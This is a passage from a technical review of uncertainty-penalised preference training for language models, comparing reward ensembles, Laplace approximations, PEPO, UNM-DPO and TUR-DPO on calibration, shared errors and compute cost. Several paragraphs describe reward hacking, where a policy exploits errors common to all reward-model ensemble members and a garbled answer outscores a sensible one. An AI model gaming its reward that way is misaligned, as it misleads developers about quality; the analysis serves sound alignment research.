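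The rule also discards the overall level of uncertainty. If the developer trains the reward models on ten times as many pairs, their uncertainties should shrink by a factor of about three. The rule would then make α about three times larger and restore the old penalty. The multiplicative scheme has the same property. Its temperature is $\tau = \bar u/\log(1+z)$, where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty, so at $z = 30\%$ a response of average uncertainty gets a factor of 1.3, however small the average is.

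Choosing $z$ by the quality of the trained policy therefore tunes the penalty strength for one dataset, model and length of training, but it doesn't make the stated uncertainties match the actual errors.

Two details of the rule could cause problems in an implementation. Houliston and colleagues do not specify whether the mean implicit reward covers chosen responses, rejected ones or both. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both, which would make the mean negative and turn the penalty into a bonus. The formula also divides by the average of $u_w - u_l$, in which positive and negative values can cancel. For four pairs with raw shifts of 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is only 0.025. A target of 0.165 then gives an α of 6.6, which increases the first shift to almost 4. Dividing by the average absolute shift would make it 0.30 instead.

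Abas and colleagues warn against weights that depend on the policy being trained, because a pair that the policy already favours may gain influence and reinforce that preference. They recommend computing weights from a frozen or delayed model, watching for a rising correlation between weights and the policy's confidence, and running a random-weight control, which their own ablations do not include.

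### Errors that all members share

Calibration on held-out pairs can also fail because ensemble members make the same mistakes. The score that member $k$ gives a response can be written as

$$r_k = r + s + e_k$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error common to all members and $e_k$ is the member's own error. The standard deviation across members measures the spread of $e_k$ and contains no information about $s$. Adding members makes the average of the $e_k$ smaller but leaves $s$ as it was.

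The garbled list of cancer treatments in Houliston and colleagues' appendix suggests how large $s$ can be. The ensemble scores the list at 3.125 ± 0.272 and the sensible answer that annotators chose at 0.648 ± 0.249. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 2.477 has a standard deviation of 0.37, so it is 6.7 standard deviations wide. If the uncertainties were calibrated and Gaussian, the chance that the sensible answer is better would be about one in a hundred billion. Even if the two errors always moved in opposite directions, the chance would be only about one in a million.

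No penalty strength would correct the ranking. Putting the chosen answer above the garbled list would take a penalty of about 108 times the uncertainty, and at that strength the answer that annotators *rejected* would rank above both. The rejected answer has a slightly lower uncertainty than the chosen one, so it ranks higher at any multiple above about 50. The uncertainties don't order the errors correctly either, since the garbled list has a lower uncertainty than plain DPO's short and harmless answer, at 0.346. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have overfitted to the style of the Anthropic data, and suggest using a more powerful reward model.

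In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that RLHF reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give quite different rewards once a policy optimises against them. An ensemble can detect this kind of disagreement. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors and the policy exploited them.

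Houliston and colleagues' five reward models all start from the same pretrained GPT-2, so they are closer to the weaker kind of ensemble. Barla and colleagues' policies are too, because they are adapters on one frozen network. Sharing a network makes an ensemble more practical, but its members then have more errors in common.

### What the estimates cost

The table below counts the work each method adds. "One pass" means training on every preference pair once. The counts are calculated from the published designs, except where the text below gives measured times.

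| Method | Models trained | Extra work per pair | Extra cost when the model is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ensemble (five members) | Five reward models on 90% of the data each, 4.5 passes in total | Five scorings of both responses | None |
| Laplace approximation | One reward model, one pass | One gradient to build the curvature and one to compute the variance | None |
| PEPO (*L* policies) | *L* adapters on separate parts of the data, one pass in total, replacing the single DPO policy | None | *L* model evaluations per token instead of one |
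| UNM-DPO | Five auxiliary policies on about 80% of the data each, plus a small network; four passes if each makes one | One scoring by a held-out policy | None |
| TUR-DPO | None beyond the final policy, apart from a few score-rescaling parameters | Six graph extractions and checks of their claims | None |

PEPO takes almost no extra compute to train. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Barla and colleagues report 3.61 hours per pass for one policy and 0.90 hours for four policies on four processors, or 3.60 processor-hours. Their claim that PEPO trains *L* times faster than DPO therefore depends on having *L* times as many processors. Each adapter adds 0.5% to 1.5% to the number of parameters, so four add 2% to 6%.

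PEPO adds computation after training, each time the model answers. In Barla and colleagues' evaluation, exact rejection sampling took 64 times as long as the token rule. The variant that subtracts a small multiple of the standard deviation from the mean needed only 1.2 attempts per answer, which cut the time from 80 hours to about four. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so UNM-DPO's four extra training passes equal roughly twelve forward passes over the data. PEPO with three policies adds two forward passes for every token it generates. By this rough calculation, PEPO requires more extra computation than UNM-DPO once the model has generated more than six times as many tokens as the preference data contain, which a widely used model would do quickly.

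Khorasani and colleagues gave DPO and their own method, UNM-DPO, the same number of updates for the final policy, but they did not match total computation. Since the final policy trains for only about half a pass over the data, the auxiliary policies would account for nearly 90% of the training if each made a full pass. They leave a comparison at equal total computation to future work.

TUR-DPO's published compute figures are hard to interpret. Abas and colleagues state an overhead of about 15% over DPO for extracting the graphs and checking the claims. But they also report that reaching a 65% win rate on dialogue took 42 processor-hours and 3.1 billion tokens, against 48 processor-hours and 3.6 billion tokens for DPO, which implies an overhead of 2% per token. Based on the average lengths in their dataset table, 3.1 billion tokens is roughly twenty passes through all 614,000 pairs. They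 save the graphs after the first pass, so the percentage overhead falls as the number of passes grows. If the whole 15% comes from this one-time work, it equals about three passes of ordinary DPO, and a developer who trains for only one pass would need about four times as long as with DPO.

Two other comparisons in the TUR-DPO paper are too favorable to the method. The reported time of 0.88 seconds per update, against 1.41 for PPO, covers only the forward computation and the loss. The paper also estimates 8.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide for TUR-DPO and 20 for DPO, but the DPO figure seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives about 10.

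Laplace approximations seem to need the least computation for a developer who already has a reward model, especially when restricted to the last layer. The saving depends on using a simplified estimate of the curvature, and an approximation around one trained model can't reveal errors the model acquired in pretraining.

### What else the same compute could buy

For models of this size, the money spent on compute would buy few human labels. Four passes at Barla and colleagues' speed take about 14 processor-hours. At an assumed three dollars per hour and one dollar per comparison, that would pay for 43 comparisons. Spread over a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, they would have no noticeable effect. But if all 43 were about Portuguese tax law, the standard deviation in the earlier two-feature example would fall from 0.76 to 0.28. A penalty can't reduce uncertainty in this way, only limit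 the harm it does. The developer would first have to know that the dataset has too few comparisons on tax law. An uncertainty estimate is a good way to find that out, although counting the prompts on each subject might also reveal it.

Labels from a language model are far cheaper. At an assumed one cent each, the same money would buy 4,300 labels. However, they include the labelling model's errors, and collecting more labels would not remove errors that the model makes consistently.

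The other alternative is a larger reward model. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the compute for five models, each trained on 90% of the data, could train one model about 4.5 times as large on all of it. A single model gives no spread, but a larger one may have less of the error that the five models share. For the garbled list, the five models differed by about 0.27, while their average was wrong by at least 2.5 relative to the sensible answer, if the sensible answer really is better. A more accurate average would have helped much more than a more precise estimate of the spread.

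TUR-DPO's ablations offer some evidence for improving the estimator over repeating it, though the evidence is indirect because they vary graph extractions, not reward models. Increasing the number of extractions per response from three to four raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.8% to 62.9% and took about 6% more time. Replacing the default extractor with a stronger one, which reasons step by step and cross-checks its graphs, raised accuracy to 64.1%. Both gains are smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points, and Abas and colleagues do not report how much time or compute the stronger extractor takes.

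A fair test would give three teams the same budget. The first would train an ensemble and penalise uncertain pairs. The second would train a single larger reward model and use it to find and relabel suspicious pairs. The third would buy labels for the subjects the data cover worst, then run plain DPO.
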